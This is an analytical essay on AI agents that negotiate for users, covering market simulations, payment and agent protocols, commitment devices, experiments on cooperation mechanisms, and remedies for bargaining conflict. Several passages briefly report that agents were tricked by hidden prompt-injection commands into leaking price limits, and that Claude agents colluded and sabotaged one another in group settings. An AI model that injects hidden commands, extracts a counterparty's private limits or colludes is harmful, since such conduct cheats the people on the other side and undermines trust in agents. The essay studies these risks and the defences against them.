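The competition has other limits. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time, and newer models may be much harder to trick with hidden commands. The same two agents could meet over the chair, the lease and the job offer, but they didn't remember earlier dealings, so an agent that had been cheated couldn't be warier the next time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that memory could make warmth more valuable, but they haven't tested this.

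### Measuring the surplus directly

Nobody in Project Deal could tell how much surplus the market had produced, because a price shows how two people divided their gain but gives little information about its size. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating the market. Agents acting for invented customers look for invented businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the researchers wrote the customers and businesses, they can calculate economic welfare, the total gain to both sides.

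The researchers aim to compare the welfare that current agents achieve with that of ideal agents and of markets without agents. They also test how easily agents can be manipulated and whether they have systematic biases. This kind of measurement could separate the two columns of the camera table, since researchers could give better agents to one side, then to both, and see whether total welfare rises.

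Simulated customers have clear wishes, however, and the book exchange suggests that real agents often don't know what their owners want. A simulation that gives each agent a full description of its customer will probably overstate how much surplus agents produce in practice. Microsoft has made the software freely available, so other researchers can add this uncertainty. The release is also an example of a company paying for a public measurement tool, although it didn't depend on anyone buying an agent.

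### Anthropic's negotiating norms

The Financial Times's *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic, which sells agents, was considering limits on how they bargain. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the company is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, and has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, how far it should trust other agents, and whether it should carry a digitally signed document stating its user's instructions and the rules it must follow.

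The report relies on unnamed people close to Anthropic, and Clubic notes that the company declined to comment. The report describes ideas under discussion, not rules in force.

Most of these ideas would mainly protect Anthropic's own customers. An agent that asks before spending too much and doesn't believe every message it receives is a better product. A signed mandate also helps the other side, because it shows that the agent is authorized to make the offer. Only the question about fair outcomes clearly concerns restraint, meaning giving up, for the counterparty's sake, something the customer could have had.

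Anthropic could still have commercial reasons for that kind of restraint. A person who sells one camera never meets the buyer again, but a developer whose agents handle millions of sales deals with the same platforms and businesses every day, so it has a reputation to protect even when its customers don't. NDTV Profit also notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public, which gives it another reason to avoid scandals.

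Lawyers can safely be fair partly because the same professional rules bind the lawyer on the other side. If Anthropic adopted such norms alone, its customers would face agents not bound by them. In the book exchange, the loss from cooperative instructions was only 0.02 when the other agents were also Claude, but an opponent that extracts private limits could take far more. This gives Anthropic a reason to want industry-wide rules. Those rules would need some care, because an agreement to go easy on one another could also weaken price competition.

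The largest measured difference between customers came from which model they used, and the model is what these companies charge for. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, which run on its GPT-6 Astra model, for subscribers to certain paid plans. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that negotiating agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional, but could widen inequalities if well-off people get the best ones first. A norm against ruthless tactics would not narrow the gap between customers with different models.

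According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. This would give customers information they can't collect for themselves. Companies would have reason to support or resist such a test depending on how well they expect their models to do.

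Anthropic also funds research into how agents interact. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer. They struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with goals of their own, as they do in a negotiation.

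This is fair evidence that a company selling agents will spend some of its own money on how those agents treat others. It is weaker evidence about the whole market, because Anthropic presents itself as a company concerned with safety and its competitors may not do the same.

### What customers can see

Customers notice a lost deal, so they will pay for an agent that avoids one, and the MIT results suggest that warmth and preparation are easy ways to avoid one. Customers can also tell that an agent misunderstood them when the wrong book or a second snowboard arrives. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so many may be content with an agent that finishes the job and gets their wishes roughly right.

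However, individuals who can't tell that a stronger agent saved them $20 have little reason to pay $10 for it, so the arms race in the camera example may never start. This weakens the prediction that people will overspend on winning a larger share, at least when they bargain over one thing at a time. A large company can compare thousands of similar contracts and see which agent got the lower price, so overspending should appear first in corporate purchasing, unless developers persuade ordinary customers with advertisements about how much their agents win.

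Even large companies can't easily see when a better deal would have created more value. If neither agent thinks of adding free cancellation, the contract still looks complete and both sides sign it. Only someone who knew what both sides wanted would notice the loss. The designers of a simulation know this, and a platform that supplies both agents might. Corporate buyers who measure savings will reward agents for lower prices, and will get agents that create value mainly when that skill comes with general ability, as it did in the winning MIT agent.

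An owner also can't tell when an agent has leaked their price limit, because the final price looks ordinary. The developer has a better chance of finding the leak, since it can search the records of many negotiations for hidden commands. It has a strong reason to search if its corporate customers would leave after discovering a leak, and a weaker one if its customers are people selling a single camera.

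A customer who expects to deal with the same partner again has reason to care whether that partner is satisfied. A manufacturer will want its agent to keep a good supplier happy, and so will pay for an agent that is warm even in deals that would have gone through without warmth. Someone selling a camera to a stranger gains nothing from the stranger's goodwill unless the platform records it.

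## Commitment: what payment and agent protocols provide

Two agents that have agreed on good terms still need a reason to rely on each other. Suppose the traveller and the hotel settle on $240 for a night in March, with payment on arrival. If a conference then comes to town and another guest offers $300, the hotel would earn $60 more by dropping the traveller. The traveller loses nothing by cancelling if a cheaper room turns up. If each side expects the other to back out, the traveller may book a second room as insurance and the hotel may overbook, leaving both worse off than they would be with a deal they could trust.

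### Ways to bind oneself

A commitment device either changes what a party will want to do later or takes away some of its options. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind "soft" and the second "hard". An $80 penalty that the hotel must pay the traveller for breaking the deal is a soft device. The hotel would then make only $220 from the conference guest, so it keeps the room for the traveller at $240. Booking software that prevents the hotel from selling the same room twice would be a hard device.

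The easiest commitment to make is one-sided and unconditional. The traveller can pay the $240 in advance with no refund, which reassures the hotel but gives it no new reason to hold the room. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating whatever happens gets −0.5, because the other player still does best by breaking its word. Unconditional commitments work better where others want to follow a leader. Dafoe and colleagues cite a large tenant that signs up early to a new development and a big firm that adopts a technical standard.

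A conditional commitment by one side is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to make. The hotel would have to bind itself to a rule for future behaviour, and someone would have to check whether the traveller had met the condition.

In a mutually conditional commitment, each promise depends on the other. The traveller will pay if the hotel holds the room, and the hotel will hold the room if the traveller pays. Neither promise is broken if the traveller doesn't pay and the hotel doesn't hold the room, so the two sides need something that puts both promises into effect together, such as a contract that takes effect once both have signed. Dafoe and colleagues describe a political example in which some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same, so no state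 has to act first.

Dafoe and colleagues list four kinds of device that depend on wider social arrangements:

- Reputation works like collateral for a loan, since a cheat loses something valuable.
- Delegation hands the decision to a third party that both sides trust.
- Contracts attach payments or penalties to what each side does, and a court or a program enforces them.
- Hardware, such as a protected chip or a tamper-proof recorder, can show what a machine did.

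### Signed mandates

Payment companies have worked on a narrower problem. Existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). When an agent pays, the shop can't be sure that the customer wanted the purchase.

AP2 answers this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three of them at launch, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two, a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. If the traveller isn't present when the agent buys, the purchase goes like this:

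1. The traveller asks for a central room at up to $300. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows these limits, and the traveller approves them. The result is a pair of "open" mandates tied to the agent's own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The hotel signs a checkout that states the room, the date and the price of $240.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly this checkout and sends them with the open ones.
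4. The hotel's software confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and that it respects the traveller's limits. The company that holds the traveller's card details checks the payment mandate before it releases anything the hotel can charge.
5. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code must do every check. The agent may not use another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one. This rule is meant to prevent it from buying several rooms on one permission. The agent must also show each company only the limits that company needs to check.

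These steps let the hotel rely on the traveller having authorised the purchase, and let the traveller later prove what the hotel offered and at what price. They do not guarantee that the room will be free in March. If the hotel gives it to someone else, the traveller has strong evidence, but AP2 does not cover how to settle the dispute. It also does not cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. Developers can add new kinds of limit to a mandate, provided that a program can check them.

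### Messages and agent credentials

A2A, the protocol for messages between agents from different makers, covers an earlier stage. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card, send that agent a task and receive the result. Since March 2026, companies have been able to sign their agents' cards, so the traveller's agent can check that it is dealing with the real hotel.

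A signed card does not show that the hotel's agent will do what the card describes. A2A does not cover what that agent does inside its own process, according to a technical guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, it left agent identity, delegated authority and reputation to other standards it hoped would follow.

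Card networks deal with a third problem, which is that shops have spent years learning to keep automated visitors out. Visa's *From bot to buyer* says that agents often behave in ways that older fraud systems block. In October 2025 Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious program and see which customer the agent is buying for. Mastercard has a related system, Verifiable Intent. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, AP2 defines how a user gives consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that others can check.

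These protocols mostly give the seller assurance about the buyer. If the seller fails to deliver, the traveller still depends on the card protections and consumer law that existed before agents.

| System | What the other side can rely on | What it can't rely on |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user allowed this purchase, and the merchant offered these terms | Delivery, or a way to settle a dispute |
| A2A | A common message format and, with a signed card, the identity of the agent's publisher | The agent doing the task or keeping its word |
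| Card networks' credentials | A recognised agent is acting for a real cardholder | Honest bargaining, or any promise that doesn't involve a card payment |

### How far companies have adopted them

A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). AP2 had more than 60. These figures don't measure transactions, since a company can support a standard without sending any messages through it.

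The best-described deployments are on phones. Huawei's assistant Celia uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other manufacturers so that users can ask the assistant to start a call. These agents come from different companies and cooperate, but they act for the same user, so they have little to bargain over. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists supply chains and financial services, where the two sides' interests could well conflict, but it gives no figures for the volume of use.

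Agents now make card payments on a small scale. Visa reported its first completed transactions in December 2025 and planned pilots in Europe and Asia for early 2026. By July 2026, "a couple of marquee merchants" in Europe had fully adopted the Trusted Agent Protocol, according to a Visa executive quoted by Payment Expert (2026). Banks including Barclays and BBVA have joined a Visa programme in which Visa says they test agent payments with live cards and real shops.

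### Replacing the negotiator with a rule

The buyer and seller of the used camera could have avoided paying for better agents if both had trusted a program to split the surplus. Cognizant, an IT services company, has built such a program. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes this "arbiter" in *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026). The arbiter sets the price by a fixed rule. Agents may search, compare and talk, but no language model chooses a binding number.

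The buyer's side records the most it will pay, and the seller's software submits the least it will accept, *S*, as a sealed bid. Neither side sees the other's figure. The arbiter sets an upper limit, *U*, at the lower of the buyer's maximum and the seller's catalogue price. If *S* is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter picks the price that maximizes (*U* − price) × (price − *S*), which is the midpoint between *U* and *S*.

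In Hodjat's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050. The seller will accept no less than $910, and the buyer will pay no more than $1,000. The arbiter sets the price at the midpoint, $955, so each side gains $45. This price maximizes the product of the two gains, which is 45 × 45 = 2,025, compared with 35 × 55 = 1,925 at $965. If the buyer's limit were $900, the arbiter would report that no agreement was possible. The buyer must approve any offer before money moves.

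With a mechanism like this, neither agent needs to be skilled at resisting pressure, hiding its limit in conversation or knowing when to walk away, and a ruthless agent gains nothing over a polite one. The prompt injection that did so well at claiming value in the MIT competition would not help either, since the arbiter doesn't read the messages.

The rule does less to ensure honesty. A buyer who reports a ceiling of $940 gets a price of $925 and saves $30. A seller who reports a floor of $950 to an honest buyer gets $975. If both do this, the floor is above the ceiling and they lose a deal worth $90. Cognizant acknowledges that the method does not guarantee truthful bids and that the final price can give information away. In the example, a buyer who knows the rule can work out the seller's floor by doubling the $955 price and subtracting its own $1,000 ceiling. A follow-up demonstration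 with an imaginary hotel, in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), limits repeated negotiations over the same booking, so that an agent can't find the floor by trying one offer after another. An agent that can return under a new name might get round this limit.

The arbiter also works only for what the two sides can write down as a price. If the traveller's limit is $300 and the hotel's is $180, it returns a price of $240, and each side gains $60. If adding free cancellation raised the limits to $330 and $190, the price would be $260 and each side would gain $70. The arbiter doesn't look for such improvements, so it would calculate this price only if somebody thought of free cancellation and submitted it as a separate request. Hodjat lists timing, quality, cancellation terms, loyalty benefits and risk among the things the price may leave out.

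Someone must also run the arbiter. Hodjat expects this would have to be a company both sides trust, and warns that it could become a bottleneck. Cognizant has published the code and describes the arbiter as a minimum viable implementation, but the firm reports no paying customers. The example is therefore better evidence that a mechanism can do a negotiator's job than that firms are buying such mechanisms.

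### Which mechanisms worked in a controlled comparison

In *CoopEval*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms using the same agents and games. They told six language model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions for the full set of match-ups.

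In all four main games, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each player has a reason not to. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits all of them. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower sum, but the lower bidder gets $2 extra and the higher bidder loses $2. Each player wants to name slightly less than the other, so careful players end up at $2.

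The researchers then changed the rules around the game in one of four ways:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners and can see a new partner's record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's past partners behaved.
- With mediation, players can let a program decide for them. It might cooperate if everyone delegates to it and defect if only some do.
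- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does.

A contract can make cooperation the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract makes anyone who cheats pay the other player 2, cheating a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the other player does, while cheating earns 1, so both cooperate.

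The table converts the average scores so that 0 stands for the result when everyone cheats and 100 for the result when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
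| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always cheated, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This counts against the hope that general progress in AI will make models more cooperative, although the models were following the researchers' instructions.

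Contracts worked far better than the other mechanisms in the public goods game, where each player deals with two others at once. Repetition worked best in the trust game. Reputation also helped a good deal there but had no effect in the Traveller's Dilemma. The agents were often unsure what a partner's history meant, and with reputation they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents lacked an agreed way to interpret the records, and warns that other designs might produce a different ranking.

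The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as any other choice. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. General-purpose models therefore already had much of the skill needed to draft an agreement, without special training, but in the unmodified games they had no way to make one binding.

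Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to 99 or 100. With no mechanism, it fell from 7 to 2, because the model that sometimes cooperated lost its users. If real markets behave like this, competition between agents will favour cooperative ones only where a suitable mechanism is already in place.

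The best results in the experiment depended on enforcement that the researchers supplied, so contracts always took effect and mediators always did what they had announced. Repetition needs no enforcer, but it depends on agents meeting the same partner again, which often won't happen on an open market. The games also had so few possible moves that a contract could cover all of them, whereas a contract for a hotel stay can't cover everything the parties might do. Charities, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, helped to pay for the work, as did public funders and an industry safety fund.

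### Promises that no protocol yet supports

The 2026 joint funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for ways to make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. One proposal relies on agents having code that others can read, which people don't. Each side sends a short program that keeps the deal if the other side's program is identical and breaks it otherwise. If both send this program, both keep the deal, and neither gains by altering its own copy, because the other program would then break the deal.

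The idea is of limited use so far. A short program is easy to read, but nobody can read a large language model in the same way. Each side also has to know that the program it read is the one that will run, which protected hardware could help to prove. The program must also control what was promised, because even if it promises a hotel room, the manager can still give the key to somebody else.

Signed mandates can prove that the hotel promised a quiet room, but not that the room was noisy, so someone has to hear both sides and decide. For small sums, this procedure must cost less than the amount in dispute. Ratings don't remove the need for it. Tewolde and colleagues remark that a reputation system works only if it judges disputes between two players correctly.

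Sometimes both sides want to change a deal after making it. Suppose the conference guest offers $400 for the room. The hotel could pay the traveller $100 to give it up and keep $300 instead of $240. The traveller, who would have gained $60 from the stay, would be better off too. A rigid device prevents this exchange, and with Cognizant's arbiter any change in requirements means a new deal. But if the device makes changes easy, the hotel could wait until the traveller arrives at midnight and then ask for another $50. A good procedure would have to distinguish these two cases. Requiring both sides to consent isn't enough, because a tired traveller will agree to pay the extra $50.

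Reputation is hard to carry over to agents because their owners can copy, modify and delete them, as noted in the call. Suppose a seller's agent earns an excellent rating over 500 honest deals. The owner makes 200 copies, and on the same evening each takes a $300 deposit and delivers nothing. The owner collects $60,000 and loses one rating. Reputation works as collateral only if each promise puts something at risk, and here a single rating backs all 200 promises. An update can also make a rating unreliable without any bad intent, since the new version may behave differently from the one that earned it.

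The simplest solution is to attach the record to the company or cardholder behind the agent. Signed cards and card credentials make this easier, at least for established firms.

### Lock-in, and the companies with a reason to pay

According to the joint call, protocols tend to put usefulness before security, and network effects then make them hard to replace. Part of A2A's history fits this judgement. Google released A2A in April 2025, and within four months IBM had merged its competing protocol into it. Signed cards came only with the first stable version, eleven months after the release, when many companies had already built on earlier versions. But widespread support has not yet stopped developers from adding protections, since A2A did get signed cards and the mandates in AP2 have also changed since its launch. The plans the Linux Foundation listed in April 2026 include better testing,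 a registry and security guidance, but do not mention commitments or disputes.

Optimists can reply that payment firms have their own reasons to fund trust. When someone misuses a card, the bank that issued it or the merchant usually bears the loss, and a card network will carry fewer payments if people distrust them. Visa says that agent commerce won't happen without trust in agents.

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced two groups to write standards for agents, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports. Google gave AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, people from Mastercard and Visa, which compete for the same payments, co-chair the payments group. When a large firm gives away a working standard, it becomes safer for other firms to follow. The donation also benefits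 Google commercially by helping it stay deeply involved in the field, as Nawrocki points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026).

This gives good reason to expect steady spending on identity, consent and evidence, since weaknesses there lead directly to fraud. The incentive to protect other promises is weaker. If a supplier's agent promises to reserve stock for a buyer who has not yet paid, then sells it to someone else, the buyer may lose a lot of money, but no payment firm bears the loss because no card payment has gone wrong.

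## Conflict avoidance: rare and costly failures that sales do not reveal

Suppose a buyer and a supplier dispute a cancelled order, and both claim the same $100 deposit. If their agents can't agree, the companies go to arbitration, where each has an even chance of winning and pays $10 in costs. Arbitration is worth an average of $40 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $40. Conflict avoidance is the skill of reaching such a split.

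### Why parties fight over something they could share

War also destroys things that both sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that essentially two mechanisms explain why rational leaders fail to reach a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. They may have private information about their strength and determination and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to convince the other side that they will keep a deal.

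Private information could also cause a fight over the deposit. The buyer has an email and the supplier has a delivery record, and each thinks its own evidence gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each expects $60 from arbitration after costs, so together they want $120 from a $100 deposit. They could compare evidence, but showing it early would help the other side prepare a reply. Claiming to have a strong case achieves little, because a side with a weak case would claim the same.

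Promises are harder to rely on between states than between companies, which can usually ask a court to enforce a settlement. A state that expects to grow stronger may promise not to use that strength to demand more later. Its rival has little reason to believe this and may fight while its chances are still good.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this reasoning to AI systems that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It sets aside the explanation that some prizes can't be divided, because two countries with even chances of winning a territory could let a simulator they both trust decide who gets it, without going to war. That leaves Fearon's two mechanisms, and AI could affect both.

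Agents that can inspect one another's code may find it easier to trust promises. But an agent that nobody can interpret may find it harder to convince others, and it lacks human signals such as visible anger. Clifton also worries about commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other does, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw away their steering wheels. Monitoring might reveal these preparations in time, but it could also encourage them, because binding oneself to a threat works only if the other side can see it.

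Clifton was "not confident" that AI systems would use peaceful bargaining methods by default. The people who supervise the systems may bargain badly, and training could teach the systems human habits such as punishing unfair offers at their own expense. Even rational agents may come into conflict if each aims for a different peaceful outcome. Early engineering choices, such as how transparent to make a system, may also limit which bargaining methods are available later. Clifton's research agenda does not measure how often agents fight, but it gives reasons why greater intelligence alone might not prevent fights.

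### A fighting agent that sells well

Suppose a company sells an agent that takes the deposit dispute to arbitration unless it gets $70. Eighty per cent of its opponents yield. The rest are agents that also fight, and against them it ends up with $40. It earns 0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $40 = $64 on average, compared with $50 from an even split, so the company can truthfully advertise a 28 per cent improvement.

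If yielding agents split evenly with one another and accept $30 from a fighting agent, earnings change as follows when more owners buy the fighting agent:

| Share of agents that fight | Fighting agent earns | Yielding agent earns | Average for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $64 | $46 | $49.60 |
| 50% | $55 | $40 | $47.50 |
| 90% | $43 | $32 | $41.90 |
| 100% | $40 | none left | $40 |

The fighting agent earns more than $50 until two-thirds of all agents fight, so its early owners have no reason to complain. It also earns more than a yielding agent however many others fight, so the remaining owners have a reason to buy one. Once everyone has one, each side gets $40. In the camera example, the two better agents cost their owners only the fee, but these agents also destroy part of what they argue over.

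The early figures would not alarm anyone, since only 4 per cent of disputes reach arbitration when a fifth of agents fight. Agents that yield accept $30 when arbitration would bring them $40, perhaps because they overestimate the strength of the other side's case. Their owners see a quick settlement and never learn what a fight would have brought.

Owners would still be tempted to switch to the fighting agent if fights cost more. If a fight left each side only $10, yielding to a fighter would be sensible, but the fighting agent would still earn $58 among the same opponents. Owners would stop gaining from the switch once half of all agents fought. By then a quarter of disputes would end in a fight, and every agent would earn $40 on average, $10 less than if nobody had switched.

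### Surrogate goals

One proposed way to make such clashes rarer or less harmful is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to persuade the agent. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

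Alice must believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this might hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model decides whether a message contains a threat against the surrogate goal, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects,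 changing the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent in unrelated situations where money might burn.

The experiment used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may follow the plain instruction better. No real opponent took part, so the experiment didn't test whether people or agents making threats would switch to the harmless kind. It is also unclear how the agent should respond when it can do more than give in or refuse. Bob might answer hostile adverts with adverts of his own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

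A company could sell this feature to one customer at a time, because it benefits the owner of the threatened agent. An insurer that covers extortion might also want its clients to use it. But customers would have to accept an agent that may give up something valuable to stop a stranger from burning their own money. Most customers would never receive a threat that showed them the feature's value. The feature also works only if people who make threats know about it, which favours a public standard over one company's product.

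### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the original dispute would have ended.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to show how drivers can fail to agree on a way to avoid a crash. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, both will reject the coin. Each may also claim to expect a win just to get better terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for agreements that don't require the players to settle who would have won.

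In this method, players commit to a particular way of acting on the result of a symbolic copy of the game, then play the copy. In one example, the agreement halves every payoff and adds 2.5. A crash that would have given each driver −9 now gives each −2. A driver who swerves for a daring opponent gets 3 instead of 1, and the opponent still gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. The formula preserves each player's reasons for daring or swerving, so they should play as before, and no result is worse for either. This is possible because the game also contains an option with a larger total payoff, which one of them would normally never choose. They use it and share the gain.

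Where no such option exists, an outside investor can help. In the deposit dispute, a fight leaves each side $10 and destroys $80. The owners could agree to treat their agents' demands as symbols, so that no real fight follows. If both agents insist on $70, each company keeps $10 and the other $80 goes to an investor who bought the right to it beforehand. If a quarter of disputes end this way, that right is worth $20 on average. The companies could sell it for up to $20 and share the money, raising each company's average result from $40 to as much as $50. Each still keeps only $10 of the deposit after a clash, so their agents have no new reason to fight.

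Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this "the reverse of a typical insurance contract", because the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. They tested several of their other methods on 50,000 random games of each size and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. They did not test AI agents. The players must also agree on which improvement to adopt, and payments tended to make that choice harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method for agents that act through programs. When the programs would otherwise clash, an added rule replaces the result with one better for both.

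One owner can't use this kind of agreement alone, because both sides have to bind themselves. The most likely customer is a platform that could require it of all its users and would lose fewer deals to stand-offs. An investor would need to know how often agents clash, and nobody will have good figures until many agents have dealt with one another.

### Agreeing on what is fair

Agents can also fight without being greedy. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks an even split of the deposit is fair, and the supplier's agent thinks its owner deserves $70 for work already done. If each prefers arbitration to a settlement it considers unfair, they will go to arbitration.

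*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. An agent that wants the largest total chooses the first, and one that wants equality chooses the second. Both rules are defensible, but if the two players follow different rules, they get nothing.

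The researchers trained agents separately and then had them play together. In games with one obvious cooperative result, the agents usually found it. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse when they had the same idea of fairness and much worse when they had different ones. The researchers then built flexible agents that check whether the other side is following another acceptable rule before treating it as a cheater. These agents cooperated much more often if they shared at least one acceptable rule.

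The drawback of flexibility is that an agent willing to follow either rule ends up following the one its stubborn opponent prefers. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental. Their agents were small learning programs that knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the other side, so we can infer little about current products from the size of the effect. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have more similar ideas of fairness than those agents did.

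Customers would pay for a flexible agent if it saved deals they could see they were losing. But a stubborn agent does better against a flexible agent than another flexible agent would, so stubborn agents become more attractive as flexible ones spread. A platform could prevent this by imposing one rule, as Cognizant's arbiter does. Between platforms, somebody would have to persuade rival developers to accept a common rule, and it is hard to see who would pay for that work.

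Charities have paid for a good deal of the work on these remedies. A fellowship and the Center on Long-Term Risk supported the surrogate-goal experiments, although OpenAI gave computing credits and Anthropic gave free access to its models. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a $500,000 grant for Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. Companies may be waiting to fund more of this work until their agents have more disputes.

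### Repeat business and insurance

Companies that often deal with one another have good reason not to wait. If a manufacturer and its supplier have 1,000 deposit disputes a year and both use agents that fight, each loses $10,000 a year compared with splitting the deposits evenly. Both can see the arbitration bills and change their agents' instructions. Repeated dealing also helped in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments.

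Owners can also stop yielding by using an agent that offers an even split but goes to arbitration rather than accept less. This agent earns $50 against peaceful opponents and $40 against a fighting agent. As more owners adopt it, fewer opponents yield to the fighting agent, which earns more than $50 only while over a third of its opponents yield. The market could therefore correct itself, though only after some fights. This works best for frequent disputes of modest size.

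Liability and insurance could do the same for rare failures. For the agent with a fault that causes a $500,000 dispute once in 100,000 deals, an insurer covering all its buyers would have to charge at least $5 a deal. The insurer could charge much less for an agent without the fault, which would give buyers a visible reason to pay $1 more for the safer agent. This requires a law or contract that makes the owner or developer bear the loss, and insurers that can estimate the risk.

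So far insurers have mostly moved in the other direction. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. One of the new forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, saying that insurers are "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* explains that insurers can't price a risk with almost no record of past losses.

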